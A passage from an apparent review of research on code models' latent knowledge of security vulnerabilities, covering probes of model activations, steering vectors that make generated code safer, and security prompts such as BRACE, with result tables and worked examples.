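| Plain question | 50.3 | 48.6 | 33.6 | 49.0 | 43.8 |
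| Question with examples | 49.3 | 45.6 | 35.4 | 56.5 | 44.5 |
| Question after reasoning | 56.2 | 53.1 | 44.7 | 55.5 | 57.8 |

The probe did best for every model, but its lead over step-by-step reasoning is statistically significant only for DeepSeek-Coder. That model's answers scored 33.6%, which is too far below 50% to be chance, and reversing them would give 66.4%, better than the probe. So the answers did contain information about which version was vulnerable, even though they were usually wrong, possibly because fixed functions contain more security-related code, which makes them look like code with a security problem.

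The written verdicts were far less informative than the probabilities. The models wrote the same word for both versions in 72% to 97% of cases. This comparison favors the probe, though, because its scores have many decimal places and almost never tie. Wiryadi doesn't report how often the probe would be right about unfamiliar weaknesses if it also had to answer yes or no.

Lbath and Amini (2026) tested yes-or-no decisions on PrimeVul's test pairs in *REVA*. They gave three newer open models each function with some context, including a description of likely attacks on that part of the program. A probe classified 59% to 60% of the functions correctly, 7 to 9 percentage points more than the same model did when it answered the same prompt directly. The probe got both versions right in 20% to 22% of pairs and both wrong in only 2% to 3%.

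Unlike the models, the probe was trained on 3,789 labelled pairs from PrimeVul, so some of its advantage may come from learning how that benchmark assigns its labels. The model's own reasoning also nearly closed the gap in one case. VulTriage, a system that makes three calls to the model and generates about 25,000 tokens per function, reached 59.2% with GLM-5.3-Flash, against 60.0% for the probe. This suggests that GLM's direct verdict was a poor measure of what the model could work out. With the other two models, VulTriage stayed near 54%.

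### Ordering pairs without being able to classify them

Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, studied eight open models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters, using C functions before and after a security fix. They computed the average activations of the vulnerable versions, *v̄*, and of the secure ones, *s̄*, and took the direction from one to the other:

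*d* = (*v̄* − *s̄*) / ‖*v̄* − *s̄*‖

The denominator scales the direction to length 1. A pair counts as correctly ordered if the vulnerable version lies further along *d* than its fix. In the main analysis, 87% to 88% of held-out pairs were correctly ordered across most layers. Averages for groups of the eight models were between 83% and 86%.

Linear probes on the same activations were much worse at classifying functions one at a time. Melo and colleagues measured this with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable function scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Their best linear probe reached 0.648, and a small neural network did no better.

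These results are compatible, because the AUROC compares functions from different pairs. Suppose a probe gives these scores:

| Function | Vulnerable version | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Greets a visitor | 2 | 1 |
| Looks up a user | 4 | 3 |
| Unpacks an archive | 6 | 5 |
| Runs a command | 8 | 7 |

The vulnerable version scores higher in all four pairs, but a function's score depends much more on what it does than on whether it is safe. The unsafe greeting, for example, scores below the safe archive function. When each vulnerable function is compared with every fixed one, the vulnerable function scores higher in only 10 of the 16 comparisons, for an AUROC of 0.625. No cut-off classifies more than five of the eight functions correctly.

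Melo and colleagues' method does not support their conclusion that the models represent vulnerability as a relation between two pieces of code. The models processed each function separately, without a second version for comparison. The researchers made the comparison themselves by subtracting one version's activations from the other's, which cancels everything the two versions share. A simpler interpretation is that a fix shifts the activations slightly in a fairly consistent direction, and that larger differences between functions hide the shift.

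Code review allows this subtraction because every proposed change has a before and an after version. A model writing `greet` from scratch has no fixed version to compare with its draft. To detect the flaw, it has to do something closer to classifying code in isolation, where the signal is weak.

### DeepGuard and the last layer

One possible reason vulnerability information doesn't reach the output is that it fades before the last layer. In *DEEPGUARD*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes at every layer of five code models and recorded how confidently each probe detected vulnerable code.

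| Model | Layers | Peak layer | Confidence at peak | Confidence at last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-Coder-8B | 32 | 9 | 99.95% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 36 | 9 | 89% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 24 | 7 | 66% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 32 | 22 | 80% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 28 | 27 (last) | 88% | 88% |

In four of the five models, the probe's confidence was highest well before the last layer (layers are numbered from 0). The last layer is used to predict the next token, so information that has little effect on that prediction may become harder for a probe to detect there. But a probe can be confident and wrong, so its confidence is a poor measure of its accuracy.

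The ordering result of Melo and colleagues also weakened at the end of the network, from 87–88% of pairs to 70%. Their results differ from those of Huang and colleagues on the one exception. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, their isolated-function probe peaked at layer 19 at an AUROC of 0.657 and fell to 0.585 at the last layer. The weakening may therefore be more general than the table suggests, but the location of the peak seems to depend on the data and the measure.

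Huang and colleagues used their finding to design DeepGuard, a way of training models to write safer code. It combines the activations of the last four layers, and a small network turns them into a security score for each token. For every pair of secure and vulnerable programs, training penalises the model if the average scores are too close together:

loss = max(0, Δ − (score of secure program − score of vulnerable program))

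The margin Δ is the gap that training aims for. Two more terms reward the model for predicting secure code and keep its output probabilities close to those of the original model.

DeepGuard also keeps a tally for every token in the vocabulary, which rises when the token appears in secure training programs and falls when it appears in vulnerable ones. While the model writes, DeepGuard adds this tally to the model's token scores, with more weight if the prompt looks risky. This makes tokens such as "if" and "subprocess" more likely and "format" less likely.

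DeepGuard raised Seed-Coder-8B's joint rate from 61.8% to 80.7%. Without the tally the rate was 61.5%, so the retrained weights alone did not improve it. Combining four layers did help, since the complete system reached only 73.8% when it used just the last layer. But Seed-Coder's signal peaked at layer 9, which DeepGuard never uses, so the gain is weak evidence that DeepGuard recovered knowledge from the middle of the network.

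One test task is almost the same as `greet`. On that task, an original model escaped the visitor's name correctly but left out the required paragraph tags, so its code was safe and failed the functional test. That model already had the knowledge to apply this defence without special training.

### What else a probe could be reading

Vulnerable functions differ from safe ones in ways other than security. If most of the vulnerable examples come from one project, a probe can do well by detecting that project's function names. Pairing each vulnerable function with its fixed version removes this shortcut because both versions usually have the same name and author. It also creates a new shortcut, since the safe version is always the later one and fixes tend to add code.

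Cichoń and Dmitruk trained linear probes on 67 models to tell vulnerable C and C++ functions from their fixed versions, and the probes ranked 76% to 83% of the pairs correctly. A classifier that saw only weighted counts of words and symbols ranked 73% correctly, and calling the shorter function vulnerable was right 91% of the time. Among pairs of nearly equal length, the median probe still ranked 78% correctly, against 64% for the word counts, so the probes detect something besides length. But where the fix had removed code, the median fell to 55%. The probes seem to detect something that fixes add, plausibly a check, and would be of little use for flaws fixed by deleting a dangerous call.

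Wiryadi reports no test of length, so picking the shorter function might beat 61–67%. Melo and colleagues removed the effect of length from their isolated-function probes, and the peak AUROC hardly changed, but they give no length-corrected figure for the 87–88%. They acknowledge that their direction may partly capture code changes in general. Checking this would require pairs in which developers changed C code for reasons other than security, and the closest dataset they found, in C++, has 16 examples.

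Surface features also affect the models' own predictions. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier only on classic code metrics, and it found vulnerabilities about as well as leading language models. Changing one of these metrics tended to shift the language models' predictions by a corresponding amount.

How researchers split their data can also distort the result. If the unsafe `greet` is in the training set and the safe one is in the test set, the probe is tested on almost the same text it was trained on, but with the opposite label. Researchers therefore keep both versions in the same set. In Melo and colleagues' work, this changed the AUROC by 0.055 when the probe used only the last token. Wiryadi kept whole projects together, which also prevents a probe from using patterns specific to a project.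 When Lbath and Amini separated projects in this way, accuracy fell by only 1 to 3 points. For GLM, accuracy was 6 points lower on the test set than in cross-validation, probably because the test set contains newer code.

A probe also learns from its labels, so a powerful one could learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this, using probes that read a word's part of speech. In the control task, each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. Nothing about grammar helps to predict these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

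selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its accuracy is much weaker evidence about the network, because it could learn almost any labelling. This is a reason to prefer linear probes, and to be more careful with a probe like Lbath and Amini's, which has 570,000 parameters.

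Cichoń and Dmitruk trained probes on shuffled labels, and these ranked only 42% to 50% of pairs correctly. That makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for the real results, but it doesn't exclude length, because length can't predict shuffled labels either. Ruling out a shortcut such as length requires a control designed for it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control in a study of reasoning, where a state's position in the chain could reveal the answer. It shuffles labels only among states at the same position, so a probe trained on the real labels can beat the control only by using information other than position. A similar control for code would shuffle labels only among functions of equal length.

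### Signals before the first line of code

The probes described so far used activations from finished code. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) trained probes on activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict whether the resulting program would both work and resist the attack. The prompts came from CWEval, with small changes that were often a single character.

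The average AUROC was 0.753 for weaknesses where the program must check or transform outside input, such as SQL injection, and 0.674 for those where security depends on one setting, such as the length of a key. Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that a model determines the general structure of a function before it starts writing but chooses individual settings when it reaches them. They grouped the weaknesses by hand, so the difference needs to be confirmed on other tasks.

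A probe could predict insecure code without detecting any knowledge of security. For example, it could predict from a model's activations that the model will leave names unescaped, even if the model never learned to escape them. Each of these probes also covered variations of a small number of tasks, so it may have learned which typing errors damage a prompt.

The typing errors are better evidence for the elicitation explanation. In one task, DeepSeek-Coder-33B wrote code to unpack an archive and included a check that stopped files from landing outside the chosen folder. When the researchers changed "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" in the task description, the model left out the check, even though it had shown it could write one.

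### How much the probes show about knowledge

The probe's success rate of 61–67% is modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing. A probe that recognised a fraction *k* of the flaws when given both versions of the code, and guessed on the remaining pairs, would rank *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 of the pairs correctly. A rate of 61–67% would therefore require it to recognise 22–34% of the flaws. The real probe may instead be picking up a weak signal in many pairs.

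The result is still evidence that these models contain some general information related to security. In all five models, the probe trained on four weaknesses beat chance on others. It ranked 64% to 80% of cases correctly for vulnerabilities that shared a type with the training data, so part of what it detects is specific to the weakness. Wiryadi's early attempts on weaknesses found mainly in C and C++ did no better than chance. The other studies found a signal in those languages, so the cause is more likely to be too little or unsuitable training data than a lack of information in the models.

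Saying that a model "knows" a function is vulnerable suggests that the model could tell this function from a safe one without seeing the fix, and that the information in its activations concerns the flaw itself rather than the amount of checking code. Neither follows from the 61–67% result. SecReason gives better evidence of knowledge, because its models wrote defences that passed exploit tests after a generic instruction to reread the draft.

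A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Activations preserve much of the text that produced them, so a probe could probably read whether a function's name starts with "g", even if this never affects the model's answers. Cichoń and Dmitruk note that they didn't test their probe on an untrained network of the same design. If it worked there too, the signal would come from the text, not from anything the model had learned.

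Similar doubts apply to *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025). Its linear probes also detected vulnerable code, and they worked better when the prompt included labelled examples. To find out whether the model uses a direction when it writes code, researchers have to change the activations along that direction and check whether the code changes.

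## Changing activations to make the same model write safer code

Steering adds a fixed vector to a model's activations while it writes code, to test whether the model uses that vector's direction. The prompt and weights stay the same, so if the code is safer, the added vector must be the reason. A probe can't show this because it only reads the activations.

### Building a steering vector

Researchers usually compute the vector much as Melo and colleagues computed their direction, by subtracting average activations *h* at one layer, but here it points from vulnerable to safe:

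*v* = mean(*h* of safe programs) − mean(*h* of vulnerable programs)

While the model writes something new, they replace the activations at that layer:

*h* ← *h* + α*v*

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the model towards vulnerable code. In an imaginary layer with two activations, two pairs of functions might look like this:

| Function | Vulnerable | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Greets a visitor | (3, 1) | (3, 4) |
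| Looks up a user | (5, 2) | (4, 5) |
| Mean | (4, 1.5) | (3.5, 4.5) |

The steering vector is (3.5 − 4, 4.5 − 1.5) = (−0.5, 3). Suppose the model has written `"<h1>Hello, " +` and will write either `escape` or `name` next. Its activations are (4, 1), and the later layers give `escape` log-odds equal to the second activation minus 2. Without steering, the log-odds are −1 and the probability of `escape` is 27%. With α at 0.5, the activations become (3.75, 2.5) and the probability rises to 62%. With α at 1, it is 88%.

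Steering also applies the same change to activations at tokens where nothing needs escaping. If the change is too strong, the model may escape its own heading tags or stop writing sensible code, so studies of steering need functional tests as much as studies of prompting do.

### A correction for each weakness

Yu, Mangal and colleagues asked in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* whether models handle vulnerabilities badly because they haven't learned enough about them or because prompting is ineffective.

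They first asked seven open models and a Claude model whether a program contained a particular weakness. The prompt described the weakness and included two vulnerable and two safe examples. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B judged 23% of the vulnerable programs and 74% of the safe ones correctly, an average close to chance. Claude judged 63% and 43% correctly. Linear probes trained on only 50 to 150 examples per weakness did much better on the same kind of data. For the Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, the probes were right 69%, 79% and 82% of the time, compared with 51%, 49% and 40% for the models' answers.

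For steering, Yu and colleagues computed a separate correction *v*_j for each of nine weaknesses. Before each new token, a probe for each weakness reads the current activations. If probe *j* detects a risk, the system makes this change:

*h* ← *h* + e^(−λ*t*) *v*_j

Here *t* is the number of tokens already written, and λ sets how quickly the correction fades. Without fading, repeated corrections build up and damage the output. The results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B show why both restrictions are useful. The security ratio is the share of programs in which CodeQL finds none of the main weaknesses.

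| Version | Security ratio | HumanEval pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Correction at every token | 81.7% | 77.0% |
| Correction without fading | 85.8% | 69.6% |
| Both restrictions | 84.3% | 82.0% |

The paper's headline security gain of 8.9% is in percentage points, from 76.8% to 85.7%. It comes from a variant in which a small neural network computes the correction from the current activations. The headline gain of 2.1 points on HumanEval comes from a different variant, the one in the table, which takes its direction from the probe's weights. The simple difference of means reached 84.0%, so most of the security gain doesn't need the extra network.

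The evidence is weaker than the main result suggests. The best variant gained 1.2 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.7 for the 14-billion one. Security and function scores come from different benchmarks, so the results don't show how often code was both secure and working. If the corrections controlled security, subtracting them should make the code clearly less secure. For the 7-billion model, subtraction gave security ratios between 75.5% and 80.4%, depending on the variant, so some variants made the code look safer. Yu and colleagues suggest that the nine corrections partly cancelled each other out when subtracted together. That is possible, but the evidence that the corrections control security still comes mostly from one model.

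### The Format-Reliability Gap

Sandoval and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Insecure Code Generation in LLMs*, give a more specific account of why a model might not use what it knows. They report that models which write insecure code correctly identify and explain the vulnerability when asked directly, a discrepancy they call the Format-Reliability Gap. In their account, the network represents the security problem from its earliest layers, but this has no effect until the final layer, where it competes with the demands of formatting the output well. Sandoval (2026), in *The Format-Reliability Gap*, writes that these demands outweigh the security signal.

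The proposed repair uses a steering vector for each type of vulnerability to strengthen the signal at the layer where it is outweighed. In tests of six vulnerability types on five models from three architecture families, this reduced insecure generation by up to 74%. If that is a relative reduction, it would take a model from 80% insecure programs to about 21%. The 74% figure is the best result, and the average reduction could be much smaller.

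The behavioural half of the argument relies on asking the model direct questions, and a model that flags almost all code as insecure will also appear to recognise its own mistakes. A correct explanation of the flaw is better evidence than a yes, but the same model should also judge the repaired program secure.

The claim about the earliest layers may partly reflect the wording of the prompts. *Many Repairs, One Direction* (Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues, 2026) describes the vectors as coming from paired instructions to implement something securely or insecurely. In the first layers, a token's vector mostly represents the token itself. If the prompts in a probing experiment differ in a word such as "securely", a probe can separate them almost perfectly in those layers even if the network has recognised no risk in the code. A convincing test of early recognition would keep the security wording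 the same and vary only the code.

A successful repair at the final layer also doesn't show that the failure began there. The model multiplies its last activations by a matrix *W* to get a score for every possible next token. Ignoring a rescaling step that most models apply first, steering at this point gives:

*W*(*h* + α*v*) = *Wh* + α*Wv*

The added term α*Wv* is the same at every step, so steering the final layer with a fixed vector gives each token a fixed bonus or penalty, much like DeepGuard's tally. A bonus for `sha256` and a penalty for `md5` would make programs safer even if the model had never learned that MD5 is weak.

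Sandoval and colleagues conclude that insecure generation is "an interpretability problem, not a training artifact", but evidence about where the failure happens can't exclude training as its cause. Training set the weights of every layer, including the last, and a model that has mostly seen unescaped greetings could well end up with a final layer that favours them. Sandoval lists as open questions whether the single-layer account holds across architectures and scales, and whether vectors for several weaknesses interfere with each other. Sandoval (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as a Security Tool*, adds that other unsafe behaviours may not be so clearly confined to one layer.

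### Heads that encode safety and heads that drive it

In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao (2026) studied smaller parts of the network called attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Their main model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers.

The model wrote its own training examples. It answered each task's ordinary prompt ten times, and CodeQL sorted the answers into safe and vulnerable ones. This gave 4,260 pairs of safe and vulnerable answers, covering five weaknesses. In another 5,082 pairs, the vulnerable answer was written under an instruction such as "skip input validation". Yan and Yao used this second set only to study individual attention heads.

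To find out whether a head affects security, they set its output to zero and measured how the model's preference for the safe program changed:

effect = [log *p*(safe) − log *p*(vulnerable)] without the head − the same difference with the head

Each log-probability is an average per token, so a longer program doesn't automatically get a lower score. A negative effect means the head normally promotes safe code.

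They ran this test on the 256 heads whose probes were most accurate. The rank of a head's probe barely correlated with the head's effect, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.02 for the five weaknesses. The head with the largest effect ranked between about 65th and 250th by probe accuracy. The 768 heads they didn't test may include more influential ones.

Steering the heads with the most accurate probes lowered the code's vulnerability rate by an average of 9 points, while steering the heads with the largest measured effects lowered it by 21 points. This is direct evidence that choosing heads by probe accuracy can miss the ones that most affect the code. It also confirms that some of the network's safety information influences what the model writes.

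The stronger steering often broke programs. On path traversal, the share of correct programs fell from 72.9% to 54.3%. Yan and Yao's method, DuoSteer, therefore adds a second vector, computed from safe programs that work minus safe programs that don't. With *z* for a head's output, the update is:

*z* ← *z* + α_s *v*_safe/σ + α_c *v*_correct/σ

Dividing by σ, the standard deviation of each activation, puts different heads on the same scale. Each term applies only at the heads that most affect the property it targets, so most steered heads get only one term. The table gives results before and after steering.

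| Weakness | Vulnerable | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9% → 30.0% | 72.9% → 61.4% |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9% → 3.9% | 90.2% → 82.3% |
| Code injection | 51.0% → 37.2% | 25.5% → 27.5% |
| Poor certificate checks | 5.9% → 7.8% | 41.2% → 60.8% |
| Unsafe deserialisation | 64.7% → 0.0% | 58.8% → 94.1% |

The abstract gives an average reduction of 26.9%, but this should be in percentage points, and these rows average 26.1. Cross-site scripting and unsafe deserialisation account for almost 90% of the reduction. The increase on certificate checks is one program out of 51.

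Deserialisation rebuilds objects from stored data, and Python's `pickle` can run code that an attacker has hidden in that data. Nearly all the training pairs fix this weakness by replacing one kind of call with another, so the vector has a simple change to capture. Yan and Yao found that steering generally worked better for weaknesses with one dominant kind of fix, though five weaknesses are too few to establish a rule.

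Yan and Yao's summary score multiplies the share of correct programs by the share of safe ones. This equals the share of programs that are both correct and safe only if safety and correctness are independent, which is doubtful. By this score, the gains are statistically significant for three of the five weaknesses. GPT-4.1 judged correctness, and unit tests showed the same direction of change for the three weaknesses that had them. Yan and Yao used the test tasks themselves to choose the settings in the table. With settings chosen on separate data, DuoSteer still beat the unsteered model on four weaknesses. On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, the average reduction in vulnerability was smaller, about 13 points.

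They also found that security hints in a prompt shift the activations almost at right angles to the safety vector, so steering probably doesn't work by imitating a reminder. The angle is only weak evidence about how the two methods differ, because two unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

### One direction for many weaknesses

If each weakness needs a separate vector, the model may have learned many small preferences, such as one library call over another. The model more likely has some general notion of secure code if a single vector improves code across many weaknesses.

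Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, built such a vector from multiple-choice questions. Each prompt showed the model a secure and an insecure version of the same code, labelled (A) and (B), and ended with one of the two answers. The vector is the average difference in activations between the secure answer and the insecure one. Because every prompt contains both versions and the labels are assigned at random, differences in length or vocabulary can't directly affect the vector, as they can when researchers compare two separate programs.

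They computed the vector from 50 Python pairs and used it on 91 tasks in Python and C/C++ covering 34 CWEs. Unit tests checked function and static analysers checked security. These are the joint rates with the vector subtracted, absent and added:

| Model | Subtracted | No steering | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 31.6% | 33.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.6% | 49.7% | 52.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.1% | 44.2% | 48.7% |
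| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 47.3% | 52.8% | 60.3% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 42.9% | 42.1% | 48.2% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 42.2% | 45.5% | 46.4% |

Adding the vector improved all six models by 0.9 to 7.5 points, and subtracting it hurt four. On CWEval, the joint rate rose by 1 to 3 points in the four models tested. These gains are modest but consistent, and they include only code that also works.

Lu and colleagues tested the idea more thoroughly within cryptography. They took 12,000 programs in Java, TypeScript, C# and Python and made secure and insecure versions of each that differed in one decision, such as whether to use SHA-256 or SHA-1, or a random or fixed key. The decisions covered ten kinds of misuse. They arranged the code for each program in four ways, which gave 48,000 pairs.

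Subtracting the insecure version's activations from the secure version's gives a "repair vector". Repair vectors for the same misuse pointed in similar directions across languages, with average cosine similarities between 0.61 and 0.69, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. For different misuses in the same language, the averages were only 0.10 to 0.13. So most of a repair vector is specific to the misuse, and a small part is shared across misuses.

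Their method, CrypSteer, isolates the shared part. Some kinds of repair produce vectors more than ten times as long as others, so it first scales each one to length 1, giving *u*_i. It then looks for directions *v* of length 1 that make this average large:

(1/*N*) Σ (*u*_i · *v*)²

It chooses whichever of the ten leading directions points towards the secure version for the most kinds of misuse. When Lu and colleagues computed the direction from 70% of the programs, 89% to 98% of the remaining repairs pointed the same way along it, depending on the model.

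In all five models, adding this one direction raised the share of programs with a secure cryptographic choice by 5.3 to 15.0 points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 11 to 29 points. This consistency makes the result the clearest causal evidence from steering. Adding the direction raised the share of programs that were both secure and valid by less, 2.3 to 9.7 points. "Valid" means that the code parses or compiles and contains the required operations, which is a weaker standard than passing functional tests. Doubling the steering strength lowered this combined share in four models because more programs were invalid.

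Lu and colleagues also compared their direction with two others at the same layer and strength. One came from instructions, following Sandoval and colleagues, and the other from multiple-choice answers, following Wendlinger and colleagues. The table gives the share of programs with a secure choice.

| Model | No steering | Instructions | Answers | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.1% | 66.6% | 75.5% | 77.1% |
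| CodeGemma 7B | 46.3% | 51.2% | 51.5% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.2% | 60.3% | 63.2% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 64.2% | 64.4% | 65.4% | 69.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 61.9% | 63.4% | 62.2% | 68.7% |

The direction derived from instructions did worst in four of the five models. This doesn't refute the 74% figure, since Lu and colleagues used one shared vector in a middle layer rather than a separate one for each vulnerability. They also picked the layer using their own program pairs, which may favour their method. Still, the effect of vectors built the same way can evidently vary widely between set-ups.

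### Where the signal is

The studies disagree about which layers matter.

| Study | Best layers for reading security | Layers or heads steered |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Last | Last |
| Sandoval and colleagues | Readable from the earliest | Last |
| Yan and Yao | 9–11 of 32, or last for certificate checks | Heads scattered across layers |
| Wendlinger and colleagues | Around 15 of 32 | 13–15 of 32 in Llama 3.1 |
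| Lu and colleagues | 11–18, out of 27–32 | The same |

Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. Wendlinger and colleagues found that steering late layers barely changed the model's answers to their multiple-choice questions, but this is weak evidence against a failure in the final layer. Steering the final layer with a fixed vector can only add a fixed amount to each token's score. The secure answer was (A) about half the time and (B) the other half, so no fixed amount could help with both. Late steering would therefore fail on this test even if it worked well on code, where the safe choice is often the same token.

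The best layer also depends on the weakness. Huang and colleagues hold that vulnerability cues can be spread across layers and become harder to detect near the output, whereas Yu and colleagues got their best results from the last layer. Yan and Yao found both patterns in one model: the best layer for certificate checks was at the very end, while the best layers for the other four weaknesses were much earlier. A study that averages over several weaknesses could therefore find a different best layer if it included different weaknesses.

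*Repairing LLM Executions for Secure Automatic Programming* (2026) identifies stored knowledge that contributes to vulnerable code and intervenes when the model is about to access it. This approach is closer to the idea that a model has learned bad patterns too well than to the idea that a good signal gets lost before it reaches the output.

Steering a middle layer tells us more about what a model knows than steering the final layer. A vector added at layer 14 of 32 still passes through more than half the network, and later layers can respond to it differently depending on the code. If the same vector leads to a parameterised query in one program and a longer key in another, the specific defence must come from the network rather than the vector.

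### What the labelled pairs add

Someone who thinks the model lacks knowledge could object that the vector supplies it, because the vector carries the judgements of the people or tools that labelled the programs. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up 8 kilobytes, as much as a few pages of security advice, so it has plenty of room for those judgements.

Yan and Yao's pairs weaken this objection because the model wrote both the safe and the unsafe version in each pair. CodeQL identified the safe one, but the model could already write the defence. The vector could therefore have made the model more likely to write that code without teaching it how. This is close to the elicitation explanation, although the model may have lacked knowledge of why the safe version was better. The method also needs tasks on which the model sometimes writes safe code, so it provides little evidence about defences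 that a model never produces.

Lu and colleagues also tested leaving the target misuse out of the data used to compute the direction. For example, they steered a program's choice of hash function with a direction computed only from the other nine misuses. Security still improved by 3.9 to 13.2 points, compared with 5.3 to 15.0 when the data included the target. When they also left out the target language, the gains were 4.5 to 13.4 points. Because the data had no examples of the target misuse, most of the improvement probably drew on something the model had already learned.

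However, some of the ten misuses are closely related. The secure version uses SHA-256 for both plain hashes and message authentication codes, and it replaces a constant with a random value for keys, salts and initialisation vectors. A direction computed from some misuses could therefore work on others without representing security in general. A harder test would compute the direction from cryptography alone and check whether it reduces cross-site scripting vulnerabilities.

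Steering also tends to lower security more than it raises it. Lu and colleagues' direction raised Llama's security by 15 points and lowered it by 29 when reversed, and Wendlinger and colleagues also found it easier to steer a model towards insecure answers. Missing knowledge would produce this asymmetry, since steering can make a model leave out any defence it has learned but can't make it add one it hasn't. The asymmetry could equally arise because there are more ways to make a program insecure than to secure it.

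All the models with published steering results in these comparisons have between 3 and 16 billion parameters. Steering requires access to a model's activations, which closed commercial services don't give to outside researchers. Yan and Yao say it is an open question whether the same heads matter in models with 70 billion parameters or more. The trend within Yu and colleagues' small range of sizes doesn't show whether steering would help larger models less. Their largest model gained the least, but it had little room to improve because CodeQL had already found no weakness in 87.8% of its unsteered programs.

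## What security prompts reveal about the cause

Unlike steering, prompting works on any model, including closed commercial ones, and researchers can control how much security information the prompt contains. If a model leaves a visitor's name unescaped, researchers can add information a little at a time and see how much the model needs to write safe code.

### Five prompts for one greeting

Suppose a developer requests `greet` five times, with more help each time.

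| Added to the request | What the model still has to supply |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything |
| "Write secure code." | The risk, the defence and the code |
| "Avoid cross-site scripting (CWE-79)." | The defence and the code |
| "The name could contain a script, so escape it before adding it to the page." | The code |
| "Use `html.escape(name)`." | The right place for the call |

The second prompt is a generic reminder. The third is a targeted cue, which names the weakness without giving the remedy.

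If a model escapes the name after the generic reminder, it must already have known the rule, been able to tell that it applied and been able to write the defence, because the reminder supplies none of this. That result would be the clearest support for the elicitation explanation. A model that succeeds only once the prompt mentions "cross-site scripting" probably knew the defence but didn't recognise that the task called for it. If it needs the full description, it may never have learned the rule, or it may have known the term but not the remedy. Success only when the prompt includes `html.escape(name)` suggests that the model didn't know how to implement the defence, and it may just have copied the call.

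Real prompts separate these cases less neatly. The official name of CWE-79, "Improper Neutralization of Input During Web Page Generation", nearly states the remedy. A prompt can also change what the user seems to want. If the original request calls for an unsafe function, a reminder gives the model a reason to depart from the request, and the code can improve even if the model could already recognize the danger.

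### BRACE

In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that models often have the knowledge a task requires but fail to activate it. Their system, BRACE, separates finding the risk from writing the code. A selector model, Google's Gemma-4-31B, reads the task, without the benchmark's label or any code, and predicts which CWEs could arise. BRACE discards predictions that aren't in the CWE catalogue and adds the official names, descriptions and mitigations of the rest to the request before the target model writes the program.

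The main test used CyberNative, a collection of coding questions that each come with a safe and an unsafe answer. Four open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters answered 142 questions in each of C++, Java and Python.

| Help given | Programs rated safe |
|---|---|
| No mention of security | 17.8% |
| Generic reminder | 33.9% |
| Random CWEs, with official guidance | 44.2% |
| Model audits and repairs its own draft | 54.9% |
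| Number and name of one predicted CWE | 83.0% |
| Numbers and names of three predicted CWEs | 88.0% |
| Predicted CWEs, with official guidance | 91.2% |

The first row is the average for the drafts in the self-audit test. Most of the improvement came from the CWE names alone. Random CWEs did much worse than predicted ones, so security vocabulary can't explain the result. On C++ tasks, the rate peaked with three to five CWEs and fell below 40% with 100, probably because the model again had to work out which risk mattered.

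A small classifier, fine-tuned from Qwen3-0.6B, labelled the programs as safe or unsafe. Its labels matched CyberNative's own 95.5% of the time, but they matched human labels on 142 generated Python programs only 83.8% of the time. In that sample, it wrongly labelled 10 of the 82 safe programs as unsafe. At that error rate, a perfectly safe set of programs would score about 88%, yet BRACE's Python programs scored 94%. The classifier must therefore make different errors on BRACE's output, perhaps because it tends to label code as safe when the code resembles the dataset's safe answers. The difference between 33.9% and 91.2% is probably too large to be an artefact, but the exact percentages aren't reliable.

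CyberNative also includes requests for unsafe code. One asks for a C++ program that stores "This is a long string" in an array of 20 characters and then copies it with `strcpy` into an array of 10. The text needs 22 characters, including the one that marks its end. Xu and colleagues count the literal answer as unsafe, although a standard C++ compiler would reject it. BRACE's answer shortens the text and limits the length of the copy. On questions like this, the low score without a security prompt partly measures obedience, since a model can know that `strcpy` is dangerous and still use it on request.

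CWEval, which runs exploit tests, gives better evidence. With BRACE, joint success rose from 49.7% to 69.6%, averaged over six open models. Here a task counts as solved if at least one of ten attempts both works and resists the attack, which differs from the usual joint rate. The baseline also differs from the one in the CyberNative headline, because the 49.7% comes from prompts that don't mention security. A generic reminder alone raised it to 61.9%, so the reminder accounts for about 12 of the 20 points and BRACE's extra guidance for the other 8.

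| Model | No mention | Generic reminder | BRACE |
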